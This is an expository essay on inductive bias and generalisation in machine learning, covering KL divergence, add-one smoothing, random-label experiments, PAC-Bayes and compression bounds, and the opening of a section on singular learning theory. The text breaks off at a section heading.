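# Inductive bias and generalisation: do learned models match the distributions they were trained on?

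## What it means for a learned model to match its training distribution

Machine learning fits a function to a finite set of examples, in the hope that it will also predict well on new ones. In most current systems the function is a neural network, which computes its output through layers of simple arithmetic that depend on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, which measures how badly the network does on the examples. Generalisation means doing well on new examples from the same source. A large network can usually fit its training examples in a vast number of ways, most of which predict badly on new examples, so a good fit does not by itself explain good predictions. Something else must make training favour functions that generalise, and this is called inductive bias.

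Neural networks often fit their training data perfectly and still predict new data well. Statisticians used to take a perfect fit by a very flexible model as a sign of overfitting, or fitting accidents of the sample. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, call the combination of perfect fit and good prediction benign interpolation and argue that current explanations of it have a gap. The explanations come from classical learning theory, Bayesian statistics and singular learning theory, which is Sumio Watanabe's framework for models in which different weights can give the same predictions. Comparing these explanations requires specifying what a learned model should match.

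### Three distributions

The *true distribution* is the one that the training and test examples are assumed to come from. It is a distribution over image-label pairs for an image classifier and over texts for a language model. Nobody observes it, and for natural data it is an idealisation. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, remark that no one believes a network trained on CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs, learns the precise distribution behind the images. The *empirical distribution* puts equal weight on each training example and none on anything else. The *learned distribution* consists of the probabilities the trained model assigns.

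"Matching the training distribution" can mean matching either the empirical distribution of the training examples or the true distribution they were drawn from. A generative model that matches the empirical distribution exactly has memorised its training examples and gives everything else probability zero, whereas one that matches the true distribution generalises perfectly. Training loss and memorisation describe how the learned distribution relates to the empirical one, while generalisation error describes how it relates to the true one. Classical generalisation bounds limit the difference between a model's error on the training sample and its error on the true distribution. When researchers build the data source themselves, such as a random process that emits sequences, they can measure the learned distribution's distance from the true one directly. With photographs, they have to rely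 on held-out samples.

The usual measure of distance comes from the way most such models train. A model that gives probability $Q(x)$ to an outcome $x$ incurs a log loss of $-\log Q(x)$ when $x$ occurs. If the outcomes come from $P$, adding and subtracting $\log P(x)$ inside the average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[-\log Q(x)] \;=\; -\sum_x P(x)\log P(x) \;+\; \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} \;=\; H(P)+\mathrm{KL}(P,Q).$$

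The entropy $H(P)$ is the expected loss that remains even for a forecaster who knows $P$. The other term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra loss from predicting with $Q$ when $P$ is true. It is never negative and is zero only when $Q$ equals $P$. Since $H(P)$ does not depend on the model, lowering expected log loss on fresh data lowers the KL divergence by the same amount.

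The identity holds for any distribution in place of $P$. If we use the empirical distribution $\hat P$, the left side becomes the average training loss, which equals $H(\hat P)+\mathrm{KL}(\hat P,Q)$. Training on log loss therefore moves the model towards $\hat P$, and a model flexible enough to represent $\hat P$ minimises the loss by matching it exactly.

### Ten draws from three outcomes

Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and ten draws contain six of the first, four of the second and none of the third. The probability that ten draws miss the third outcome is $0.8^{10}$, about one in nine. The empirical distribution, (0.6, 0.4, 0), minimises the training loss, but its KL divergence from the truth is infinite because it gives zero probability to an outcome that occurs a fifth of the time. Mourtada (2025), in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative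 entropy*, makes the same point about language. To produce new sentences, a model must give positive probability to word sequences absent from its training text.

A remedy from Laplace is to add one to every count before dividing. The counts become 7, 5 and 1, out of a total of 13. The table gives the losses in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Prediction | Probabilities | Loss on the ten draws | Expected loss on a new draw | KL divergence from the truth |
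|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical distribution | (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.673 | infinite | infinite |
| Add-one smoothing | (0.538, 0.385, 0.077) | 0.754 | 1.109 | 0.080 |
| The truth itself | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.897 | 1.030 | 0 |

The ranking on the sample is the reverse of the ranking on new draws, and the true distribution fits these ten draws worse than either alternative does.

The 0.077 assigned to the third outcome comes from the add-one rule, not from the data. As Mourtada notes, this rule coincides with Bayesian prediction from a uniform prior over all distributions on the three outcomes. Adding one half to each count instead leaves only 0.043 for the third outcome and raises the KL divergence to 0.16 nats. Add-one smoothing helped here because its preference suited the true distribution. If the true distribution had been (0.6, 0.4, 0), add-one smoothing would have given a KL divergence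 of 0.08 nats, while the plain empirical distribution would have given zero.

Mourtada gives an upper bound on the average KL divergence of add-one smoothing over repeated samples, and it holds for any true distribution. For three outcomes and ten draws, the bound is 0.167 nats. According to *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025), the lowest worst-case average any method can achieve is about $(K-1)/2n$ for $K$ outcomes and a large number $n$ of draws, and add-one smoothing is within a factor of two of it.

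The guarantee loses its value when outcomes vastly outnumber examples, as they normally do for text and images. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows $10^{30}$ ten-word sequences. After a billion training sequences, add-one smoothing would assign less than one part in $10^{20}$ of its probability to the sequences in the sample and spread the rest evenly over the others, almost all of them gibberish. No general-purpose rule avoids this problem. As *Uniform Discrete Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal for Estimating Distributions* (2026) recounts, without any restriction on the true distribution, the best achievable worst-case KL divergence is of order $\log(1+N/n)$ for $N$ possible outcomes and $n$ examples, which does not shrink towards zero while $n$ is far below $N$. Better rates are possible when the true distribution concentrates on a comparatively small set of outcomes. A successful language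 model must therefore exploit some regularity in its source by giving some unseen sequences much more probability than others, which add-one smoothing cannot do.

### Many weights, one data set

A model is *overparameterised* when it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit its training data. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) notes that neural networks typically have "many more parameters than training examples". It helps to distinguish a network's weights from the function they compute. In *my criticism of singular learning theory*, a 2023 post, the AI researcher Joar Skalse describes a network as a space of weight settings, a space of functions and a *parameter-function map*, which takes each weight setting to the function those weights compute.

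Many weight settings fit the same data for two separate reasons. The first is that many settings compute the same function. Shuffling the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. So does doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it, for the common neuron type whose output scales with its input. Some weights may also feed parts of the network that play no role. None of these differences affects predictions. The second reason is that different functions can agree on every training example but give different predictions on other inputs. Redundancy alone doesn't explain why networks generalise, because a network can often still express functions that fit the training data and predict badly elsewhere. Skalse's post points out that networks can often fit the real training set together with random labels on the test set.

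A model with two weights shows how training can arrive at one of many solutions that fit the data equally well. The model predicts $y = w_1a + w_2b$ and has one training example, $a=1$, $b=1$, $y=2$. Every pair of weights that sums to 2 fits this example perfectly, but the pairs differ on new inputs. For $a=1$, $b=-1$, the weights (1, 1) predict 0, (2, 0) predict 2, and (5, −3) predict 8. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, which on this example always changes both weights equally. The starting weights therefore determine which perfect fit it reaches. It stops at (1, 1) if it starts at (0, 0), and at (2, 0) if it starts at (1, −1).

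Rewriting the model as $y = w_1a + 3w_2b$ changes only the parameter-function map. The model can express exactly the same functions as before, but gradient descent from (0, 0) now stops at (0.2, 0.6), and the prediction for the new input is −1.6. In *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) draw the general lesson from linear regression: gradient descent from the origin finds the solution that fits the data with the smallest weights, and the function this solution gives depends on how the architecture scales each feature.

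Many functions can fit the same training set. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) treat two functions that fit it as the same if they give the same labels on the test set. With ten classes and 1,000 test inputs, that leaves $10^{1000}$ possibilities, only one of which labels every test input correctly. Their small test case uses yes-or-no functions of seven binary variables, which have 128 possible inputs. Training on 64 of them leaves $2^{64}$ functions that fit. Exactly half of these output yes for any given unseen input, so a learner that picks among them uniformly at random does no better than guessing on the other 64.

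*Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one function to another when both fit the data equally well. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. In 1980, according to *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025), he applied the word "bias" to any basis for choosing a generalisation other than consistency with the training examples. Sterkenburg and colleagues distinguish this tie-breaking from regularisation, which gives up some fit in return for something else. By that standard add-one smoothing is regularisation, because it gave a training loss of 0.754 when 0.673 was achievable. In an overparameterised network, different functions can fit the data equally well, so a bias can favour one of them without any loss of fit.

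Inductive bias may come from the architecture. Drawing the weights at random gives each function some probability, and these probabilities form the *function-space prior*. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that, from a Bayesian perspective, this prior controls generalisation, rather than the prior over weights as such. Bias that comes from the training algorithm, without an explicit penalty in the loss, is called *implicit bias*. Most theory describes it as a preference for simpler functions, often through small weights or low-rank matrices, though *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) cautions that rigorous analysis is mostly limited to simple settings. Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, asked which implicit bias is best for linear models with Gaussian data. The conditions under which they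 find it involve the distribution of the true coefficients. The best bias depends on the target being learned, consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems, under which all learners do equally well on average over every possible target.

### Two questions about generalisation

In the comments under Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, separated two questions about generalisation. Skalse accepted the distinction, which clears up much of the dispute. The first question is how an overparameterised model can generalise at all, when classical versions of Occam's razor penalise a model for every parameter. The second is why neural networks in particular, out of all possible overparameterised models, generalise well on natural data.

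Very flexible models can generalise well, as an example from Wilson shows. Wilson took degree-15 polynomials and penalised each coefficient more heavily the higher its power. On three regression problems of varying complexity, this model did as well as or better than both a degree-2 polynomial and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial, at every size of training set. The penalty biased the model towards simpler curves without reducing its flexibility. Wilson concludes that good generalisation from very flexible models is neither mysterious nor peculiar to neural networks. Skalse also found it unsurprising, from a Bayesian point of view, that such generalisation is possible.

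That leaves the behaviour of actual networks unexplained. Nobody built a growing complexity penalty into them, and many overparameterised models generalise badly. Murfet required an answer to include some fact about neural networks that does not hold of overparameterised models in general, and an account of what makes a data set "natural". The second part is easy to neglect. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that calling the preferred functions "simple" gives no reason why they should suit the data. In the ten-draw example, too, the uniform prior explains what add-one smoothing predicts, but we need the true distribution to explain why that prediction was good.

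Practitioners tend to ask how to improve a network that already generalises. Mingard and colleagues warn against confusing this with the question of why networks generalise at all. A change of optimiser that raises accuracy by two points may have little to do with why the network is eighty points more accurate than guessing.

### Inputs the training distribution rarely produces

Even a perfect match to the true distribution doesn't determine how a model behaves on prompts that never occur in it. KL divergence weights the model's error on each text by that text's probability under the true distribution, so completions of such prompts have no effect on it. Errors on rare prompts have very little effect. If a prompt occurs once in a billion texts and the model's completions of it are off by 10 nats, the overall KL divergence rises by a hundred-millionth of a nat.

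Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) tested this experimentally in *Position*. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They gave it openings such as "abaa", which no training string can begin with, and checked whether the completed strings had equal numbers of a's and b's. They did in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 training runs. Two other models received an extra training signal about such openings, which was helpful for one model and poisoned for the other. All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but their success at extending the rule differed widely. Because log loss on the training distribution could not have produced the 43.7% rate, the researchers attribute it to inductive bias.

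The arithmetic is not specific to this toy grammar. The same paper proves, for an idealised source, that if a distribution can pick up a new task from examples in its prompt, there are distributions arbitrarily close to it in KL divergence that fail to do so once the prompt is long enough. Trained systems show a milder form of the effect. Models with similar validation accuracy "can differ substantially out of distribution", as *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) puts it in a discussion of medical imaging, often when they were trained identically except for the random seed. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues see this as a reason to study the internal structure of networks, because two models can compute the same answers on the training distribution by different methods, and the method determines what happens elsewhere.

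The evidence on this question comes from several kinds of work, each with its own limits. A theorem holds whenever its assumptions do, but real training often violates them, and a worst-case bound may be far from typical behaviour. Solvable models give exact predictions and can prove that a mechanism is enough to produce an effect. However, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that linearised networks, which are among the most tractable of these models, do not learn new features, so they often overestimate how much data a real network needs. Controlled experiments can isolate a cause by changing one ingredient at a time, but only at scales where it is practical to train many networks. Tests of trained systems show what a particular network learned but usually not why, and for natural data the true distribution is not available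 for comparison.

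## Classical generalisation bounds and the random-label experiments

Classical learning theory looks for guaranteed limits on the *generalisation gap*, the difference between a model's generalisation error and its error on the training sample. The guarantees assume that the examples are drawn independently from the true distribution, but nothing else about that distribution. For networks that can fit almost anything, most of these guarantees are too weak to be useful. Researchers disagree about whether the useful ones explain why networks generalise.

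### From one function to a finite class

Take a classifier $h$ that someone fixed before seeing any data. Its training error $\hat R(h)$ is the fraction of the $n$ examples it gets wrong, and its generalisation error $R(h)$ is the probability that it gets a new one wrong. The training error is an average of $n$ independent zeros and ones. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, limits the chance that it falls far below its expected value:

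$$P\big(R(h)\ge \hat R(h)+t\big)\;\le\; e^{-2nt^2}.$$

With 50,000 examples, the chance that the training error is too low by a full percentage point is less than one in 20,000.

The inequality does not apply directly to a trained model, because training chooses the function after looking at the examples. In a large class, some functions have a low training error by luck, and those are the ones that training seeks out. The remedy is to ask that no function in the class has a misleading training error. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, which is the union bound. For a class of $|H|$ functions, the chance that any of them is off by $t$ is therefore at most $|H|e^{-2nt^2}$. Setting this equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in the class satisfies

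$$R(h)\;\le\;\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound holds for every function in the class at once, so it holds for whichever one training picks. This property is called *uniform convergence*. Its usual two-sided form also limits how far the training error can exceed the generalisation error. The bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm, so it grows slowly. With 50,000 examples and $\delta=0.05$, the gap is at most 1.0 percentage points for a class of 1,000 functions and 1.5 for a class of a billion.

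### Infinite classes

A network with real-valued weights can express infinitely many functions, so $\ln|H|$ is infinite. But many of those functions give identical labels on a finite sample. For example, a rule that labels points on a line positive if they lie above a threshold has infinitely many possible thresholds, but it can label $n$ points in only $n+1$ ways.

The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, builds on this observation. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold can label the lower of two points yes and the higher no. For straight lines that divide a plane it is 3. If the VC dimension is $d$, the number of ways to label $n$ inputs grows no faster than about $n^d$, and the bound on the gap is of order $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$. A class of yes-or-no classifiers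 has uniform convergence for every true distribution if and only if its VC dimension is finite. The number of parameters does not determine the VC dimension. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which have one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

*Rademacher complexity* uses the inputs that are actually in the sample. Flip a fair coin for each input to give it a random label $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, find the function in the class that agrees best with those labels, and average the agreement over many rounds of coin flips:

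$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i h(x_i)\Big].$$

The result is 0 for a class with a single function and 1 for a class that can produce any labelling of the sample. The bound on the gap is a multiple of this number plus a small term that depends on the failure probability.

Both bounds hold for any data source, simple or not. A small function class guarantees a small gap between training and test error, but the test error will still be high if the class contains no good function for the task.

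### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) in effect ran the coin-flipping test on working image classifiers. They trained the same architectures, with the same settings, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, using either the true labels or random labels for every image. The table shows their results without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random cropping of the images. All four networks fitted the true labels perfectly. Guessing among the ten classes gives a test accuracy of 10%.

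| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 100.0% | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100.0% | 52.39% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 50.51% | 10.61% |

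Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on the true labels. The networks also fitted images of random noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted every training label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

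Explicit regularisation accounts for little of the difference between good and bad generalisation in these experiments. The small Inception reached 85.75% test accuracy without random cropping or weight decay, and 89.05% with both. The researchers also proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can produce any outputs on $n$ inputs of $d$ numbers each. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, that is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the small Inception's total.

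These results imply that bounds based on what a class of functions can fit are uninformative. A network can fit the true training labels together with random labels on other images, so the class contains functions with zero training error that get about 90% of new images wrong. A bound on the gap between training and test error that covers the whole class must therefore be at least about 0.9, even for the small Inception trained on true labels, whose measured gap was 0.14. Rademacher complexity depends on the inputs but not their true labels, so it has the same value, close to 1, for the network that generalised and the one that did not. Zhang and colleagues raise a similar objection to uniform stability, which measures how much the trained model can change when one example changes and also does not depend on the labels.

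Gradient descent itself found the functions that fit the random labels. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this also counts against the reply that gradient descent reaches only a small, simple class of the functions a network can express. They add that noise can keep every classifier at, say, 10% error or more on the true distribution. A network that fits its training set perfectly then has a gap of at least 0.1 between its training error and its true error, so no valid bound on that gap can shrink to zero as the training set grows.

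Networks that fit random labels still learn something about the images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), pre-training on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images sometimes helped a network when it later trained on fresh images. In other settings this pre-training hurt, because the later layers had become too specialised.

### Uniform convergence over the functions that training reaches

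The random-label results do not rule out a narrower bound that counts only the functions gradient descent reaches on data from the true distribution. Many researchers tried this after 2016, often by replacing the number of weights with some measure of their size or their distance from the starting point. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that such bounds could get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, until the networks classified 99% of the training examples correctly by a fixed margin. With ten times as much data, test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, while the bounds rose by a factor of almost 5. The weights had moved further from their starting point, and the bounds increase with that distance. This experiment updated the weights after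 every example, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that narrowing the class may not help. They constructed cases, including a linear classifier and a wide neural network, in which every function that gradient descent outputs has a test error of at most some small $\epsilon$. Even when the class contains only these functions, the best two-sided uniform convergence bound on the generalisation gap is larger than $1-\epsilon$.

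A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose each input has a signal part, which reveals the class, and a noise part with far more dimensions than there are training examples. Gradient descent from zero builds the weights by adding training examples from one class and subtracting those from the other. The weights then contain the signal and a copy of each training example's noise. The noise in a new example is almost perpendicular to those copies, so the signal determines the prediction, which is correct.

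Reversing the noise in every training example, while leaving the signal alone, gives a sample that was just as likely to occur as the original. The classifier's weights contain a copy of the original noise, which counts against the correct label on each reversed example. If the noise is strong enough to outweigh the signal, the classifier gets all of these examples wrong. By symmetry, for almost any sample, training on its reversed version would have produced a classifier that is nearly perfect on new data but wrong on every example in the sample itself. Uniform convergence has to cover that classifier as well.

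Here the error is high on the sample and low on new data, which is the harmless direction, so a one-sided bound could in principle ignore this failure. Nagarajan and Kolter considered this and showed that PAC-Bayes bounds, which researchers usually state in one-sided form, are also nearly useless in their examples. They do not rule out that uniform convergence works with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Their theorem covers only constructed cases, though the MNIST measurements suggest that image classifiers have a similar problem. The theorem also does not contradict the classical one about VC dimension. As *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains, uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability in general and still fail to explain one algorithm's success on one distribution.

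### Charging for the chosen solution

The derivation for finite classes gave each function an equal share of the failure probability $\delta$, but the shares can be unequal. Before seeing the data, choose a prior probability $P(h)$ for each function in a countable class, and allow function $h$ a failure probability of $P(h)\,\delta$. The shares still add up to at most $\delta$. Solving $e^{-2nt^2}=P(h)\,\delta$ for each function separately gives the *countable-hypothesis bound*. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ satisfies

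$$R(h)\;\le\;\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2n}}.$$

The bound now depends on the prior probability of the function that training chose, instead of on the size of the class. The lower that probability, the looser the bound. The bound holds even if the prior is incorrect and the training algorithm does not use it, although a badly chosen prior makes the bound loose.

File sizes offer a convenient prior. If a coding scheme fixed in advance can describe $h$ in $L$ bits, and no description is the beginning of another, then $P(h)=2^{-L}$ is a valid choice and $\ln(1/P(h))$ equals $L\ln 2$. Take a network with 500,000 weights stored at 32 bits each, trained on 50,000 examples. It takes 16 million bits, and if we ignore the small term for $\delta$, the bound on the gap is

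$$\sqrt{\frac{16{,}000{,}000\times 0.693}{100{,}000}}\approx 10.5.$$

No error rate can exceed 1, so this bound is *vacuous*, meaning that it rules nothing out. If the trained network compresses to 5,000 bits, the same formula gives 0.19. The bound falls below 1 only when the compressed size is under about 144,000 bits, or 0.3 bits per weight. When the training error is exactly zero, a sharper formula applies, $(L\ln2+\ln(1/\delta))/n$, which lowers the figure for 5,000 bits from 0.19 to 0.07. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) includes a proof of this formula.

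Unlike Rademacher complexity, this bound can be smaller for true labels than for random ones. Fifty thousand random labels in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits. A network that fits all the labels reproduces them when run on the images, so its description must be at least that long on average. The bound on the gap is then at least 1.07. A network that fits true labels may have a much shorter description, because true labels follow patterns.

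A *PAC-Bayes bound* extends this idea from one function to a probability distribution $Q$ over functions, which may depend on the data. In one common form, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[R(h)]\;\le\;\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[\hat R(h)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

If $Q$ puts all its probability on one function, the KL divergence is $\ln(1/P(h))$, as before. If $Q$ is the prior restricted to a region that holds a fraction $v$ of the prior probability, the divergence is $\ln(1/v)$. A solution therefore needs only a small divergence if the training error stays low throughout a large region of weights around it, since $Q$ can cover the whole region instead of one precise setting of the weights.

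### Bounds computed for real networks

In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed PAC-Bayes bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. Wilson reports that their bounds on MNIST were non-vacuous for structured data and vacuous for noisy data, a distinction the older measures failed to make. He also cites a 2022 result for CIFAR-10, in which Sanae Lotfi and colleagues bounded the error of a network with millions of weights at 16.6%, with at least 95% confidence. For comparison, the small Inception in the random-label experiments had a measured error of 14.25%. Many such bounds apply to a compressed version of the network, whose weights lie in a low-dimensional subspace, but Wilson says the compressed networks often perform nearly as well as the originals.

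Language models bring two further difficulties. Log loss has no upper limit, and the words in a document are not independent. To limit the loss, Lotfi and colleagues mixed the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary, much as add-one smoothing does. To keep the examples independent, they first treated each document as one example. But a modern language model has hundreds of times more weights than training documents. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) recount in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* that a non-vacuous bound then required compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely degraded its performance.

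Later bounds count tokens, the words or word fragments that the model predicts one at a time. Finzi and colleagues bound the average gap per token by

$$C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{C}+\sqrt{2C}+\text{(loss from compression)},$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and $C$ is the length of the model's description in nats divided by the number of training tokens. In a typical case there are 20 training tokens per weight, which makes the best use of a given amount of computation, and each weight takes three bits. Then $C$ is about 0.1. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the four terms add up to roughly 1.8 nats per token. The training loss in such a case is about 2 nats, and uniform guessing costs about 11. They evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights, although they had to leave out the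 largest because it did not compress properly. The bound got tighter as the models grew.

A guarantee of 3.8 nats is informative, since guessing gives a loss of 11, but it is loose. Finzi and colleagues note that the actual gap is usually extremely small when a language model sees its training text only once or a few times. Their guarantee also covers only the case where each token is drawn again while the text before it stays the same. They leave open how far it carries over to entirely new documents.

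*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) obtained tighter bounds by describing how to rebuild a model instead of listing its weights. A student model generates candidate training texts, and a teacher model trained on real data selects which of them the student learns from. Anyone with the student's starting weights and the random seed can reproduce the candidates, so the list of selections is enough to rebuild the student. The code length for each selection is roughly the KL divergence between teacher and student, which is small when the two models make nearly the same predictions.

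The resulting descriptions take about one bit per weight for models trained on 20 tokens per weight. At one bit per weight instead of three, and with no loss from compression, the formula above gives a gap of about 0.7 nats. For models of up to about a billion weights, Qiu and colleagues' bounds improve with size and are better than those from an idealised 4-bit compression that loses no accuracy. They also found that, at a fixed loss, larger models have shorter descriptions than smaller ones. When a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its description grew faster than its training loss fell, and the bound was best after about one pass.

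These guarantees apply to the student, not the teacher. Qiu and colleagues can calculate the description's length, but producing the description would usually take far too long because the time grows exponentially with the divergence. This does not weaken the bound, which requires only that a short description exist.

Other recent work avoids counting all the weights in the bound's complexity term. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) bounds the error of an optimised prompt given to a fixed language model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) counts only the changes that reinforcement learning makes to a pre-trained model. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies a newer PAC-Bayes inequality to language models that grade outputs.

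### Whether the older tools are enough

Wilson concludes from such results that "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did." PAC-Bayes and countable-hypothesis bounds are decades old, and they accommodate networks that can fit noise. On this view, Zhang and colleagues showed the limits of VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, and the mistake was treating these two measures as the whole of learning theory. Wilson applies the same argument to benign overfitting and to double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as models grow.

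Wilson calls the underlying idea a *soft inductive bias*. A soft bias favours some functions over others without ruling any out, whereas a hard bias excludes some functions entirely, as a convolutional network does by applying the same weights at every position in an image. In work Wilson cites, models with a soft bias towards rotational symmetry did about as well as models with the symmetry built in when the data were fully symmetric, and much better when the symmetry was only approximate. Wilson also shows that a Gaussian process, a standard Bayesian model of functions, can fit CIFAR-10 perfectly with some of the labels altered and still generalise reasonably. Its test error rises steadily with the share of altered labels, as it did for the neural networks.

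A bound of this kind certifies a solution only after training has found it. Suppose that two settings of a network's weights both fit the training set perfectly, but one compresses to 5,000 bits and the other needs ten million. The bound guarantees that the compressible solution generalises. This guarantee is the same whether gradient descent found the solution or someone guessed it, so it gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find it. The 2026 work on reinforcement learning describes this as a central feature of PAC-Bayes, since the method leaves the selection procedure "unconstrained". But an account of inductive bias has to explain how training selects a solution.

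Sterkenburg and colleagues extend their objection about simplicity to compression bounds, which are tight only if the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior. Lotfi and colleagues justify that assumption by citing the structure in real-world data. This is plausible, but it is an empirical claim that the theorem does not prove. Classical bounds limited the generalisation gap for small classes without any such claim.

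Compressibility also depends on the coding scheme. Wilson replies that changing the programming language adds at most the length of a compiler, typically some kilobytes, which is negligible beside terabytes of data. That length does matter for small data sets. A ten-kilobyte compiler takes 80,000 bits, which with 50,000 examples is enough on its own to raise the bound on the gap to 0.74.

In terms of Daniel Murfet's two questions, these bounds explain much of how an overparameterised model can generalise at all, but not why neural networks, trained as they are, end up with compressible solutions on natural data. Some of the bounds' strongest advocates concede this. Finzi and colleagues write that their argument "falls short of explaining why the complexity is low", and Wilson calls it an open question why larger models seem biased towards more compressible solutions.

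Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, try to relate a network's description length to the course of its training. They split the training set into blocks, train on the blocks so far, and record the log loss on the labels of the next block before adding it. The sum of these losses, minus the final model's loss on all the labels, is the *prequential regret*. They prove that, for networks that fit their data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper bound on a measure of the trained network's description length. A network that predicts later blocks well after seeing only a few therefore has a short description. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the regret tracks the generalisation gap with correlations above 0.9. But the network predicts each block before training on it, so the regret largely measures errors on unseen data, and some of the correlation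 follows from how the regret is defined. Why networks learn so much from the early blocks remains unexplained.

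## What singular learning theory proves

The compression and PAC-Bayes bounds do not show which solution a learner will reach. Singular learning theory answers that question for an idealised Bayesian learner. This learner starts with a prior probability for every setting of the weights and raises or lowers it according to how well that setting predicts the training data. The updated probabilities form the *posterior*, and the learner predicts new data by averaging over it. Watanabe proved where the posterior concentrates and how close the learner's predictions come to the true distribution, for a fixed model as the number of examples grows without limit.

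### The parameter count in regular models

Let $L_n(w)$ be the average log loss of the weights $w$ on $n$ training examples, $L(w)$ their expected loss on fresh draws, and $\varphi(w)$ the prior. The Bayesian model as a whole gives the training set the probability

$$Z_n=\int e^{-nL_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw,$$

and its *free energy* is $F_n=-\log Z_n$. A lower free energy means that the model gave the training data a higher probability.

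Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model *regular* if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is always invertible. This matrix measures how quickly the model's distribution changes as the parameters change. If the model contains the true distribution, the matrix equals the matrix of second derivatives of $L$ at the best parameters, so invertibility means the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Fitting a straight line to noisy points is a regular problem.

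With $d$ parameters, the loss of a regular model has a single lowest point $\hat w$ and looks like a bowl around it:

$$L_n(w)\approx L_n(\hat w)+\tfrac12 (w-\hat w)^{\top}H\,(w-\hat w).$$

Putting this into $Z_n$ gives a Gaussian integral, which has a known value. The result is the Laplace approximation:

$$F_n\approx nL_n(\hat w)+\frac d2\log n+\frac12\log\det H-\frac d2\log 2\pi-\log\varphi(\hat w).$$

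Only the first two terms grow with $n$. Together they are the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Schwarz published in 1978. A sample of $n$ examples determines each parameter to within about $1/\sqrt n$, so the parameters that still fit occupy a fraction of about $n^{-d/2}$ of the prior. The BIC's penalty, $(d/2)\log n$, is minus the logarithm of that fraction.

### Why the derivation fails for networks

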